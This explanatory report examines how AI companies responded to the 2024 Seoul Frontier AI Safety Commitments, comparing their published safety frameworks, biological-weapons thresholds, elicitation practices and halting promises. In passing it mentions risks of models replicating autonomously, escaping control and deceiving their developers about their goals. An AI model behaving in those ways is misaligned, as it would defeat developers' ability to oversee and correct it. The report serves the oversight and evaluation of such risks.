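# Did the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments spread dangerous capability testing to more AI developers?

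## What did the Seoul commitments ask companies to do?

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are a voluntary pledge by AI companies to publish policies for handling severe risks from their most capable models. Sixteen companies had joined when the UK and South Korean governments announced the pledge on 21 May 2024, the first day of the AI Seoul Summit, and four more joined the following February. *The AI Seoul Summit*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the meeting as the second in a series that began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023. The companies had until the third summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025, to publish their policies.

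Such a policy is a safety framework. A few companies already had one in May 2024, and the pledge borrowed heavily from theirs.

### Capability tests and safety frameworks

A capability test checks whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice build a weapon. Testers want to know the most the model can do, which is often more than it does when first asked. For example, a model that refuses questions about pathogens may still have the knowledge to answer them, and someone who steals or retrains the model could extract that knowledge.

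Elicitation is the effort a tester makes to bring out everything a model can do. Anthropic (2023), the developer of the Claude models, listed several techniques for this in its first policy, including fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task), tool use, and scaffolding (software that lets a model work through a long task in steps). It would count a model as dangerous if the model could reach the ability in question with extra techniques costing less than 1% of what its training cost. OpenAI (2023), the maker of ChatGPT, promised to fine-tune a model for the particular misuse, remove its safeguards, and test this "worst known case" version. If elicitation is weak, a dangerous model can appear safe, so an outsider learns little from a bare statement that a company "tested for biological risk".

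Uplift is how much better people do a dangerous task with the model than with other available resources, such as internet search. A model that only repeats a library textbook provides almost no uplift. Anthropic chose search engines and textbooks as its baseline and deliberately excluded rival language models. Otherwise, each company could excuse the uplift from its own model by saying that other companies' models provide just as much.

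A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability at which a company says it must have stronger safeguards or halt. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "high" level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats if it gives anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course, meaningfully better help in creating such a threat. Anthropic's threshold for autonomous replication (a model's ability to keep itself running and copy itself without human help) was 50% success across a listed set of tasks. An outsider with the tasks could check whether a model met Anthropic's threshold, but applying OpenAI's requires a judgement about what "meaningfully" means.

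A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do about the results. A test alone does not oblige anyone to act. In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) found that frameworks usually have four parts: identifying risks, gathering evidence about a model's abilities, matching safeguards to those abilities, and arranging company governance so that staff follow the policy.

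The commitments centre on an if-then rule. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI models, gave a simple example in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), when it was called ARC Evals. If a test shows that a model could guide a would-be terrorist through the laboratory steps of making a bioweapon, the developer must ensure that no user can get that help from the model and that no malicious actor can steal its weights (the file of numbers that makes up the trained model). If the developer cannot prevent the misuse, it does not put the model into use, even inside the company. If it cannot prevent the theft, it secures the weights as well as it can and stops developing further models with that ability until its security improves.

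### Where the frameworks came from

Anthropic's policy took effect on 19 September 2023, a week before METR published its own account of the idea online. But Anthropic credited METR in its announcement with originating the approach, and it used METR's advice in writing the policy. OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a framework that graded risk as low, medium, high or critical. The company would release a model only if its risk, with safeguards in place, was medium or lower, and would develop a model further only if that risk was high or lower.

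Google DeepMind was the third company to publish a framework, on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) defined "critical capability levels" as the minimum ability a model would need to play a part in severe harm. They also described "early warning evaluations", which staff would run often enough to get notice before a model reached one of these levels.

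The UK government had been pressing for such policies, which it called responsible capability scaling, since before the Bletchley summit. Anthropic welcomed that effort in *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement of its practices, and hoped that every frontier developer would adopt such a policy. At Seoul, the two governments in effect took a practice that three companies had begun and gave the others less than nine months to adopt it.

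METR had warned that voluntary commitments would not be enough to contain the risks. It designed such policies as a first step for companies already concerned about safety, not as a replacement for regulation. Most of the companies at Seoul had shown much less concern.

### The text of the pledge

The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) contains eight numbered commitments under three outcomes.

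| Outcome | No. | What the companies promised |
|---|---|---|
| Managing risk | I | To assess risks before releasing a model and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
| | II | To set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to check whether a model has crossed them |
| | III | To explain which safeguards will keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights |
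| | IV | To set out what they will do if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, up to abandoning it |
| | V | To keep investing in their ability to do all of this |
| Accountability | VI | To adhere to I–V, with assigned roles and sufficient resources |
| Transparency | VII | To tell the public how they are implementing I–VI, with exceptions |
| | VIII | To explain how, if at all, outsiders help to assess the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it |

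Under Commitment II, the most important one, a company has to explain how it decided on its thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk. It should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government as appropriate. A closing note lets the company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people will use the model, or other relevant factors, as long as somebody could tell whether a model has crossed the threshold.

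That freedom matters for capability testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, describes two kinds of threshold in its report *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*. The first concerns what a model can do, and crossing it triggers closer scrutiny. The second concerns how much risk remains once safeguards are in place, and is used to decide whether the company may go ahead. Most frameworks use both in sequence. Read literally, though, the Seoul text would let a company set only a threshold for remaining risk, argue that its safeguards or its choice of customers keep the risk well below that threshold, and never measure what the model can do.

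None of the eight commitments directly requires a capability test. Under Commitment I, risk assessments "should consider model capabilities" and, "as appropriate", the results of internal and external evaluations. The closest thing to a testing requirement is outside the numbered list, in a paragraph affirming existing good practice, where companies promise internal and external red-teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) for "severe and novel threats". The same paragraph covers cybersecurity, vulnerability reporting and ways for users to recognise AI-generated sound and images.

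Commitment IV drew the most attention when the governments announced the pledge. Companies promised to develop and deploy a model further only if they judge that the remaining risk would stay below their thresholds. If no safeguard can keep the risk below those thresholds, they promised not to develop or deploy the model at all. In the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise to halt and added that regulation would have to accompany it. Each company writes its own thresholds and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them, so a company with vague thresholds has promised very little under Commitment IV.

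Commitment VII is the one that might let outsiders learn whether companies do any of this, but it has two exceptions. A company may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, which is sensible for the details of a bioweapons test, for example. It may also withhold information if publishing it would reveal sensitive commercial matters to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. In both cases it should still share the details with trusted actors such as its home government, again "as appropriate". The company decides when an exception applies, so when a test result is missing, readers of its publications often cannot tell whether the test was never run or the result was kept private.

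The pledge applies only to "frontier AI". The two governments defined this as highly capable general-purpose AI that can do many kinds of task and whose abilities match or exceed those of "the most advanced models". A company with less capable models can read this definition as exempting it.

The commitments also allow for companies' approaches to "evolve in the future" because the science is young, but a company that changes its approach must say so publicly and give reasons. All three of the early frameworks have changed since. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* reached its second version in April 2025. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the third version of Google DeepMind's framework in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, and the company added lower warning levels to that version in April 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July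 2026.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision was the hardest case for the clause. The company had long said that it would pause if it could not keep risks acceptable. Williams and Freund recount in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it dropped this commitment, arguing that a company that stops alone hands the lead to less careful rivals. Anthropic published its reasons at length and so met the duty to explain, but it is less clear whether it still meets Commitment IV. The clause covers approaches "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", which could mean that companies may revise even the promise to halt if they explain why.

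The governments named no one to review the frameworks and set no penalty for companies that broke their commitments. When a reporter asked the UK technology ministry whether voluntary commitments were enough, it replied that the agreements "speak for themselves", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

### The signatories

Sixteen companies agreed to the pledge in May 2024. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, the regulatory news service MLex (2025) reported that four more had joined. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the home countries of the original 16.

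| Home country | May 2024 | Added by 7 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google (with Google DeepMind), IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
| China | Zhipu AI | 01.AI, MiniMax |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

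Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the safety-adjacent labs, which have close ties to AI safety researchers and had safety frameworks before the summit. The other 17 signatories, the late adopters, had no safety framework when the governments announced the commitments. Any evidence that the pledge spread capability testing to new companies has to come from these 17.

The two groups differ fairly clearly by date, but not by their ties to safety researchers. Microsoft is a late adopter, but OpenAI, in its update for the 2023 UK summit, described a Deployment Safety Board the two companies shared, which had to approve either company's release of models above a certain level of capability. xAI, Elon Musk's company, had no framework, but its safety adviser was Dan Hendrycks, a well-known safety researcher who spoke for it in the UK government's press release. Magic, a small Californian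 firm that aims to automate programming and AI research, published a policy in July 2024, after the announcement but about seven months before it joined the list. Cohere was much more distant from safety researchers. In the same press release, its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named misinformation, data security and bias among the "most pressing concerns" and wanted effort to go first to the risks most likely to cause problems.

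The Seoul summit may also have led Google DeepMind to publish its safety framework sooner. Semafor's *Google DeepMind launches new framework to assess the dangers of AI models* reported that the company planned to discuss the new document at Seoul the following week. *DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the document thin and expressed hope that the company had simply rushed to release something before the summit. If so, the summit influenced one of the safety-adjacent labs too, and counting only the late adopters understates its effect. The summit is less likely to have prompted the company's testing. Dragan and colleagues reported that their team had already built a set of evaluations for dangerous capabilities and tried it on the company's best models, so at most the summit sped up the written framework.

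### From signing to acting

A company can keep part of this pledge and neglect the rest, so it helps to distinguish between signing, publishing, testing, reporting and acting on results.

A company that signed risked little beyond its reputation if it later failed to deliver. Publishing a framework took more work, and METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of these documents, still listed six signatories in December 2025 that had not published one. A published framework is also only a statement of intent. Google DeepMind, for example, released its framework in May 2024 but did not expect to have it fully in place until early 2025.

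Testing means staff or outside experts run the evaluations on a particular model, with enough elicitation to make a reassuring result informative. Reporting means the company tells the public what it tested and what it found, usually in a model card, a document published with a model that describes its abilities, limits and test results. A company can test a model without reporting the results, and the exceptions in Commitment VII give it some justification for doing so. It can also report in a single sentence that it found no serious risk, which leaves readers unable to judge the test.

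Under the if-then rule, a company whose model reaches a threshold adds the safeguard or holds the model back. Anthropic (2026) described how this worked in practice. In May 2025 it switched on its stricter safeguards for relevant models, including automated filters that block content useful for chemical and biological weapons. The thresholds proved harder to apply than it had expected. Its models came to pass most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them did not establish that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. In unclear cases like these, Anthropic added the safeguards as a precaution.

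## Which signatories published a framework by the Paris summit?

Eleven of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework when the Paris summit opened on 10 February 2025, although xAI's was only a draft. Nvidia's framework was public by March, which brought the total to 12, and it was still 12 at the end of the year. Three of those frameworks belong to the safety-adjacent labs and predate the pledge, so nine of the 17 late adopters delivered one.

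The last column of the table gives the most recent check on each company, which for most is METR's December 2025 index. The *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale technological risks, graded nine leading AI companies, including seven signatories, on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Signatory | Joined | Framework before Seoul? | First published | By 10 Feb 2025? | Latest status |
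|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | May 2024 | Yes | September 2023 | Yes | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
| OpenAI | May 2024 | Yes | December 2023 | Yes | Version 2 of April 2025 (June 2026) |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Yes | May 2024 | Yes | Version 3.1 of April 2026 (June 2026) |
| Naver | May 2024 | No | Mid-2024 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Meta | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Yes | New version of April 2026 (June 2026) |
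| G42 | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Cohere | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Microsoft | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Amazon | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| xAI | May 2024 | No | February 2025 | Draft only | Version of August 2025 (June 2026) |
| IBM | May 2024 | No | None | No | Summary of existing practices (December 2025) |
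| Samsung Electronics | May 2024 | No | None | No | Framework for on-device AI only (December 2025) |
| Inflection AI | May 2024 | No | None | No | Nothing (December 2025) |
| Mistral AI | May 2024 | No | None | No | Nothing (June 2026) |
| Technology Innovation Institute | May 2024 | No | None | No | Nothing (December 2025) |
| Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) | May 2024 | No | None | No | Nothing (June 2026) |
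| Magic | February 2025 | No | July 2024 | Yes | Published (December 2025) |
| Nvidia | February 2025 | No | By March 2025 | Uncertain | Published (December 2025) |
| 01.AI | February 2025 | No | None | No | Nothing (December 2025) |
| MiniMax | February 2025 | No | None | No | Nothing (December 2025) |

New frameworks clustered around the deadline. Naver and Magic published within a few months of the Seoul summit. No others followed for about half a year, until six companies published in February 2025, several of them within days of the Paris summit. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 published frameworks in its March edition and still 12 in its December edition. So no company that missed the deadline by more than a few weeks had published by the end of the year, and Mistral and Zhipu had still not published by June 2026.

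This timing affects how to read some widely quoted figures. The *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) states that the number of companies with frameworks "more than doubled in 2025", to at least 12. That is correct, since there were five at the start of the year, but on METR's count all of the growth came by March. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) states that 12 companies published frameworks "following" the Seoul summit, but three of them published before it.

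### The rate among late adopters

The overall rate of 60% overstates the pledge's effect, because it includes three companies that had already published a framework before signing. Several other rates are defensible, and most are close to one half.

| Who is counted | Published | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All signatories | 12 of 20 | 60% |
| Original signatories | 10 of 16 | 63% |
| All late adopters | 9 of 17 | 53% |
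| All late adopters except Magic | 8 of 16 | 50% |
| Late adopters that signed in May 2024 | 7 of 13 | 54% |
| The same 13, if xAI's draft does not count | 6 of 13 | 46% |
| The same 13, if IBM's and Samsung's documents count | 9 of 13 | 69% |

Magic is a doubtful case because it wrote its policy before it signed the commitments. Alaga and colleagues date the policy to July 2024, and a copy of the UK government's list of signatories from 22 September 2024 still named only the original 16 companies. Magic therefore wasn't fulfilling a commitment it had already made, though the summit might still have influenced the policy, which came out two months after the announcement.

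The other three newcomers joined the public list three days before the deadline, so missing it means little. It is more telling that 01.AI and MiniMax still had not published a framework ten months later. These two companies accounted for the jump in Chinese participation, from one company to three, that MLex highlighted when the new names appeared.

The fairest single figure is probably 7 of 13, because it covers only companies that signed in May 2024, had no framework at the time, and had almost nine months to write one. But the sample is small, so one company changes the rate by nearly eight percentage points.

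xAI is the company most likely to move it. The text it published in February 2025 was a draft, and the version now in force dates from 20 August 2025, more than six months after the deadline. Someone asking whether xAI published anything on time would say yes. Someone asking whether it had a policy in force on time would say no, and the rate would fall to 6 of 13.

METR lists IBM and Samsung separately from both the companies that published a framework and the six that published nothing, because IBM only summarised its existing governance practices and Samsung's framework covers AI that runs on devices. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that eight of the 20 signatories had failed to honour the commitment. They took their figures from METR's index, and their count is higher only because it includes IBM and Samsung.

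By 2026 the Future of Life Institute recorded Anthropic's and Meta's frameworks as "substantially implemented", meaning that most of their specific policies and safeguards were in operation. It recorded OpenAI's, Google DeepMind's and xAI's as still in progress. On this measure Meta, a late adopter, was ahead of two of the safety-adjacent labs. However, the institute based Anthropic's entry on the company's own survey answers, and Meta also answered the survey, so the ranking may partly reflect how confidently each company describes itself.

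Changes made since the start of 2026 are also weaker evidence of the pledge's effect. California's SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a safety framework, took effect on 1 January 2026. A large American developer that publishes or revises a framework after that date may be doing so to comply with the law.

### The Midas Project's tracker

The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors technology companies, published a report card on the original 16 signatories as the deadline passed. It checked whether each company had publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. It also gave each company a letter grade for the quality of its commitments as written and, where there was evidence, for how well it had carried them out.

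Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies received an F. The Midas Project found that ten of the 16 companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had failed on at least one component. It found vague and incomplete risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks, models that act autonomously, and models that deceive their developers about their goals.

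Ten of the original 16 signatories published a framework, and ten fell short of the commitments, with four companies in both groups. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the United Nations agency for telecommunications, gives the full breakdown from the Midas Project's tracker: six companies fully met the commitments, four met them in part and six fell short. Fully meeting the commitments required publishing a framework, so the six that did so must be among the ten publishers. The other four publishers produced frameworks that the Midas Project judged incomplete, so they count as falling short along with the six companies that published none.

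The breakdown also implies that three to five of the 13 original late adopters (23% to 38%) kept the whole promise by the Midas Project's standard, well below the 54% that published something. Meta and xAI published but fell short, so the six successes must come from the other eight publishers: the three safety-adjacent labs and five late adopters (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Microsoft and Naver). The safety-adjacent labs account for between one and three of the six, which leaves three to five for the late adopters.

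This lower range relies on the Midas Project's grades, which are the opinion of one organisation that campaigns for stricter conduct by AI companies. The pledge is also loosely worded, so two fair-minded assessors could disagree about whether a framework covers every component. They would agree much more easily on whether a framework exists. The grades are most useful for comparing companies that published a framework, since an F for a company without one mostly means there was nothing to grade.

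### What the non-publishers said

None of the eight companies without a framework appears to have explained publicly why it missed the deadline. IBM and Samsung offered something in place of a framework. For the other six, the best evidence of their reasons is what their leaders have said about severe risks in general and which other commitments they have accepted.

Mistral's views are the clearest. According to the Future of Life Institute, its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that warnings about extreme risks are often "distraction tactics" and that some large companies exaggerate them to win regulations that would shut out smaller competitors. He considers AI's influence on how people think and vote the biggest risk in the near future. In an interview in 2024, the year Mistral signed, he said there was little scientific evidence for existential risk from AI, including for the claim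 that language models can help make bioweapons. Someone who believes this would see little point in a framework built around bioweapons tests, but it is then harder to see why Mistral promised to write one.

Mistral did not publish a framework under the Seoul commitments, which have no law behind them, but it did sign the EU's Code of Practice, through which makers of general-purpose AI models can show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Zhang and colleagues, the code commits companies to establish a "Safety and Security Framework" before they put their models on the market. Establishing a framework does not mean publishing it, so Mistral may by now have an internal document that outsiders cannot read. Meta published a framework under the Seoul commitments but declined to sign the code.

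Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, signed a public statement in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Unlike Mistral, Zhipu also answered the Future of Life Institute's survey. The institute credited it with some safety research and arrangements for responding to incidents, but its reviewers criticised the company for deferring entirely to government guidance on the most extreme risks, which they called "complete passivity".

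The Chinese signatories can defer to domestic rules, which require providers of public-facing generative AI to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. As Zhang and colleagues explain, these rules mainly target content and security problems rather than catastrophic risks, so complying with them is no substitute for a Seoul framework. A voluntary Chinese pledge comes closer to such a framework. Seventeen companies signed it in December 2024, promising safety assessments before release and red-teaming, and a July 2025 revision added a promise to assess the risk of misuse "in frontier fields". Zhipu has signed this pledge too.

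Before the Paris summit, the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, noted that the Chinese pledge used language similar to the Seoul text and suggested that more Chinese signatures in Paris could help companies converge on common practices. Two more Chinese companies did sign, but none of the three Chinese signatories has published a framework under either pledge. A template has been available since July 2025, when the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a detailed framework for other developers to adopt. It includes early-warning "yellow lines" and "red lines" for cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control.

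### Do size, country or leaving the frontier explain the pattern?

Among the late adopters, size better explains which organisations published nothing than which published a framework. Six are very large listed companies: Amazon, IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung. Four of them published a framework and the other two published a partial substitute. Of the 11 smaller organisations, five published a framework and six published nothing. If size made no difference, all six that published nothing would fall in the smaller group about one time in 27. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because the line between large and small was drawn after seeing the results.

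Some smaller companies wrote frameworks too. Magic, a small start-up, wrote one before signing any commitments, and Cohere, which is far smaller than Amazon or Microsoft, met the deadline. Large companies have legal and policy departments that can write such a document and reputations with governments to protect, but neither is essential.

Country matters as well, though the evidence is weaker. Six of the eight American late adopters published a framework, compared with three of the nine based elsewhere. Chance alone would produce an American lead at least this large about one time in nine. None of China's three signatories published. The other six late adopters split evenly: Naver (South Korea), G42 (United Arab Emirates) and Cohere (Canada) published, while Samsung (South Korea), the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates) and Mistral (France) did not. South Korea and France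 each had a signatory that did not publish, even though they hosted the Seoul and Paris summits.

Some of the signatories that published no framework had largely stopped competing to build the most capable models. Inflection AI lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024, two months before it signed. Around the time 01.AI joined, it was shifting from training very large models to selling business applications. Both could plausibly say that the pledge no longer applied to them, because it covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones.

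This excuse does not apply to Mistral or Zhipu. Both were still releasing new flagship models, and the Future of Life Institute counted them among the nine leading companies in 2026. Companies could also publish a framework without having a leading model, as Naver, G42 and Cohere did. None of the three had one in May 2024, and all of them published on time.

Company leaders' statements about AI risk are a poor guide to which companies published a framework by the summit. Meta's leaders were for years among the best-known sceptics of existential risk, and its president of global affairs compared the debate to a "moral panic", yet Meta published a framework before the deadline. Cohere also published one, although its chief executive had other priorities when the company signed. Elon Musk has warned about AI since 2014, but xAI had only a draft in February 2025. Zhipu's chief executive supports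 a ban on superintelligence, but Zhipu has not published a framework.

Membership of the Frontier Model Forum better matches which companies published a framework. Zhang and colleagues list its members as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, which have agreed to share information about risks. All three late adopters in the Forum (Amazon, Meta and Microsoft) published a framework, compared with six of the 14 outside it. The three could well have picked up the practice through regular safety discussions with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But they are also large and American, and three companies are too few to tell which of these factors mattered.

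## How do late adopters' frameworks compare with those of the safety-adjacent labs?

The best of the late adopters' frameworks come close to those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Microsoft, Meta and G42 include every common element that the three safety-adjacent labs include, and Amazon lacks only one. The other five late adopters leave out much more, mostly the parts that deal with testing. The safety-adjacent labs score much higher on average, but mostly because of Anthropic and OpenAI. Google DeepMind's framework scores about the same as the better late adopters' frameworks.

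### The biological weapons threshold

All nine frameworks with capability thresholds cover help with biological weapons in some form, so this threshold is the easiest to compare. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reproduces the wording six of its members used in May 2025. METR quotes the wording of G42, which is not a member, and a later version of Google DeepMind's wording. Several companies group biological weapons with chemical, radiological and nuclear ones as CBRN.

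| Company and level | Who gets the help | Compared with | To do what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, "CBRN-3" | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Online resources of 2023 | Create or obtain a CBRN weapon and deploy it |
| OpenAI, "High" | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | Create a known biological or chemical threat |
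| Google DeepMind, "CBRN uplift level 1" | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Cause additional harm on a severe scale |
| Amazon, "Critical" | Someone who is not an expert in the subject | Other public research or tools, such as internet search | Reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon |
| Microsoft, "High" | Someone with a scientific education, or an expert with a PhD | Current tools and information, including open-weight models | Develop and deliver a known threat (or, for the expert, a novel one) |
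| Meta, first outcome (2025) | Small groups with low or moderate skill | Existing research and tools | Succeed at complex chemical and biological workflows |
| G42, "Biological threats" | Someone with only introductory biology experience | Nothing stated in the threshold | Develop a biological weapon |

The Forum saw an emerging consensus among its members, whose frameworks all set a threshold based on whether a model would significantly help people with little scientific training to obtain, produce or deliver a biological threat. An industry body has some reason to stress agreement among its members, but the frameworks' wording supports this claim, and G42's threshold is very similar.

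Some of the late adopters' wording also resembles that of earlier frameworks. Microsoft grades risk as low, medium, high or critical and deploys a model only if its risk is medium or lower after safeguards, much as OpenAI did in 2023. Amazon's "critical capability thresholds" are close in name and purpose to Google DeepMind's "critical capability levels". Borrowing is the most likely explanation, though companies that took advice from the same outside experts could also have arrived at similar wording.

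The frameworks differ in how much help a model must give, and to whom, to cross a threshold. Amazon's threshold requires a model to enable a non-expert to *reliably* produce and deploy a weapon. If a model raised a novice's chance of success from one in 1,000 to one in 50, Anthropic could well call that significant help, but Amazon could say its threshold had not been met because the novice would still usually fail. Amazon also has only one level for these weapons, so a model that helped a trained biologist design a new pathogen, but could not guide a beginner, would not cross it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta all have separate levels or scenarios for experts or well-resourced groups, and G42's threshold also covers the design of novel weapons.

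The baseline can matter even more. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) includes a comparison between a new model and existing open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download). Suppose one novice in 100 could complete a dangerous laboratory procedure with the internet of 2023, 20 in 100 with the best open-weight model, and 22 in 100 with a new model. The new model would then help 21 more novices in every 100 succeed when measured against Anthropic's baseline, the 2023 internet, but only two more when measured against the best open-weight model, as in Microsoft's comparison.

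Microsoft's approach is defensible, since withholding a model that adds almost nothing to what attackers already have would do little to protect anyone. But it means the industry can reach a very dangerous level of capability in small steps without any company crossing a threshold, which is why Anthropic excluded rival models from its baseline. The Frontier Model Forum warned of this "shifting goalpost", while noting that a baseline fixed to one year may become too rigid as other risks change. It left open which baseline is right.

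No company in either group defines how much help is too much. Anthropic refers to "significant" help, OpenAI and Microsoft to "meaningful" help, and Amazon to "material" uplift. The Forum acknowledged that developers must use their own judgement here, and that this makes thresholds hard to compare across companies.

#### How companies would measure it

Anthropic's 2025 wording describes the attacker in the most detail. Under it, Anthropic's staff should assume someone with funding, up to a year to work, full access to the model and no specialised expertise at the start. None of the late adopters' thresholds in the table specifies the attacker's time and money in this way, so their testers have more freedom to choose an easy or a hard test.

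Amazon names three methods: automated benchmarks, attempts by experts to draw out dangerous help, and uplift studies, which compare a group attempting a task with the model to a group attempting it without. Amazon promises to look for the upper limit of a model's abilities, and accepts that one evaluation usually can't show whether a model has crossed the threshold. The Frontier Model Forum similarly advises combining several kinds of evidence, covering steps such as acquiring materials, troubleshooting laboratory protocols and releasing a weapon.

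Microsoft gives the more detailed account of elicitation. Its staff may fine-tune a model on the dangerous capability, improve its prompts, connect it to tools, or have several agents work together. They should also account for the resources a real attacker would have. Microsoft's framework is about as demanding on elicitation as those of the safety-adjacent labs.

However, many Microsoft models might never reach this stage, because the company first screens them on general benchmarks for skills such as scientific reasoning, planning and software engineering. It runs the deeper tests only if a model shows "frontier capabilities", which the 2025 version of its framework defined as a significant jump beyond the best existing performance in one skill, or better-than-frontier performance in most skills. Under a literal reading, a new Microsoft model that only equalled the best model in the world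 would skip the biological weapons tests.

Microsoft justifies the rule by saying that it develops and uses many models designed for speed or low cost, and that testing all of them for weapons knowledge would waste effort. That is sensible for small models, but the rule is much harder to defend for a model that matches the leading ones, because a dangerous ability is no less dangerous when another model had it first. Microsoft also said it intends to replace the general benchmarks with more direct tests of dangerous capabilities as those tests improve.

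Meta has no fixed set of tests either. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the 2026 version of its policy, says the company will choose evaluations to suit a model's abilities and will start chemical and biological red-teaming once the model reaches "certain levels of performance" in relevant skills. Meta does not publish those levels. G42 says it evaluates models throughout their lifecycle, but its summary of its thresholds gives no pass mark.

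OpenAI's thresholds also rest on judgement. OpenAI acknowledged in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that its assessments depend on hard-to-test assumptions about how someone would make a bioweapon, and cannot definitively predict misuse.

#### What happens when a model crosses the threshold

In 2025 most of the companies made similar promises about what they would do if a model proved dangerous. OpenAI would not deploy a model at its High level until safeguards had "sufficiently" reduced the risk, according to text quoted by METR. Amazon would not deploy a model past its threshold without appropriate safeguards, and would test the model again after adding them. Microsoft went further than Amazon and promised to pause both development and deployment if it found a risk it could not sufficiently reduce.

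G42 described a looser response when it announced its framework. If a model approached a threshold, the company would add safeguards, change the system's behaviour or limit deployment. Under that wording, G42 could choose the mildest of the three, although METR says the full framework includes conditions for halting.

In its 2025 framework, Meta promised to stop development if a model reached the critical risk level and Meta could not mitigate the risk. But Meta based that level on whether the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so the promise would not apply to a model that made an attack far easier without being the only way to carry it out. The framework still covered such a model, because its high and moderate levels depended on uplift.

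### Which elements do the late adopters lack?

In December 2025, METR checked all 12 published frameworks for nine common elements. It found capability thresholds in nine frameworks, elicitation in seven, and conditions for halting deployment in nine. The three safety-adjacent labs' frameworks include all nine elements, so only late adopters' frameworks are missing any. The table covers the five elements most closely tied to testing and acting on the results.

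| Late adopter | Capability thresholds | Elicitation | When or how often to test | Halting deployment | Halting development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| G42 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Magic | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| xAI | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
| Naver | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
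| Nvidia | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere | No | No | No | No | No |
| Late adopters with the element | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 |

The remaining four elements are security for model weights, safeguards on deployment, accountability and a process for updating the policy. Eight of the nine late adopters' frameworks include all four, and Naver's lacks only security for model weights. That makes 35 of a possible 36 entries (97%), compared with 27 of 45 (60%) for the five elements in the table.

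The late adopters took up the familiar parts of a safety framework much more completely than the new parts. Many of the near-universal elements are things a large software company would do for any important product: restrict access to valuable files, filter harmful requests, assign responsibility to managers and review the policy from time to time. The elements in the table require a company to decide in advance what would count as too dangerous and to search thoroughly for it.

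Elicitation is the weakest element in the table. Magic and xAI have thresholds but no commitment on elicitation, so either could run an undemanding test, get a low result and still comply with its framework. Nvidia commits to halting but has no threshold, which makes the commitment hard to apply.

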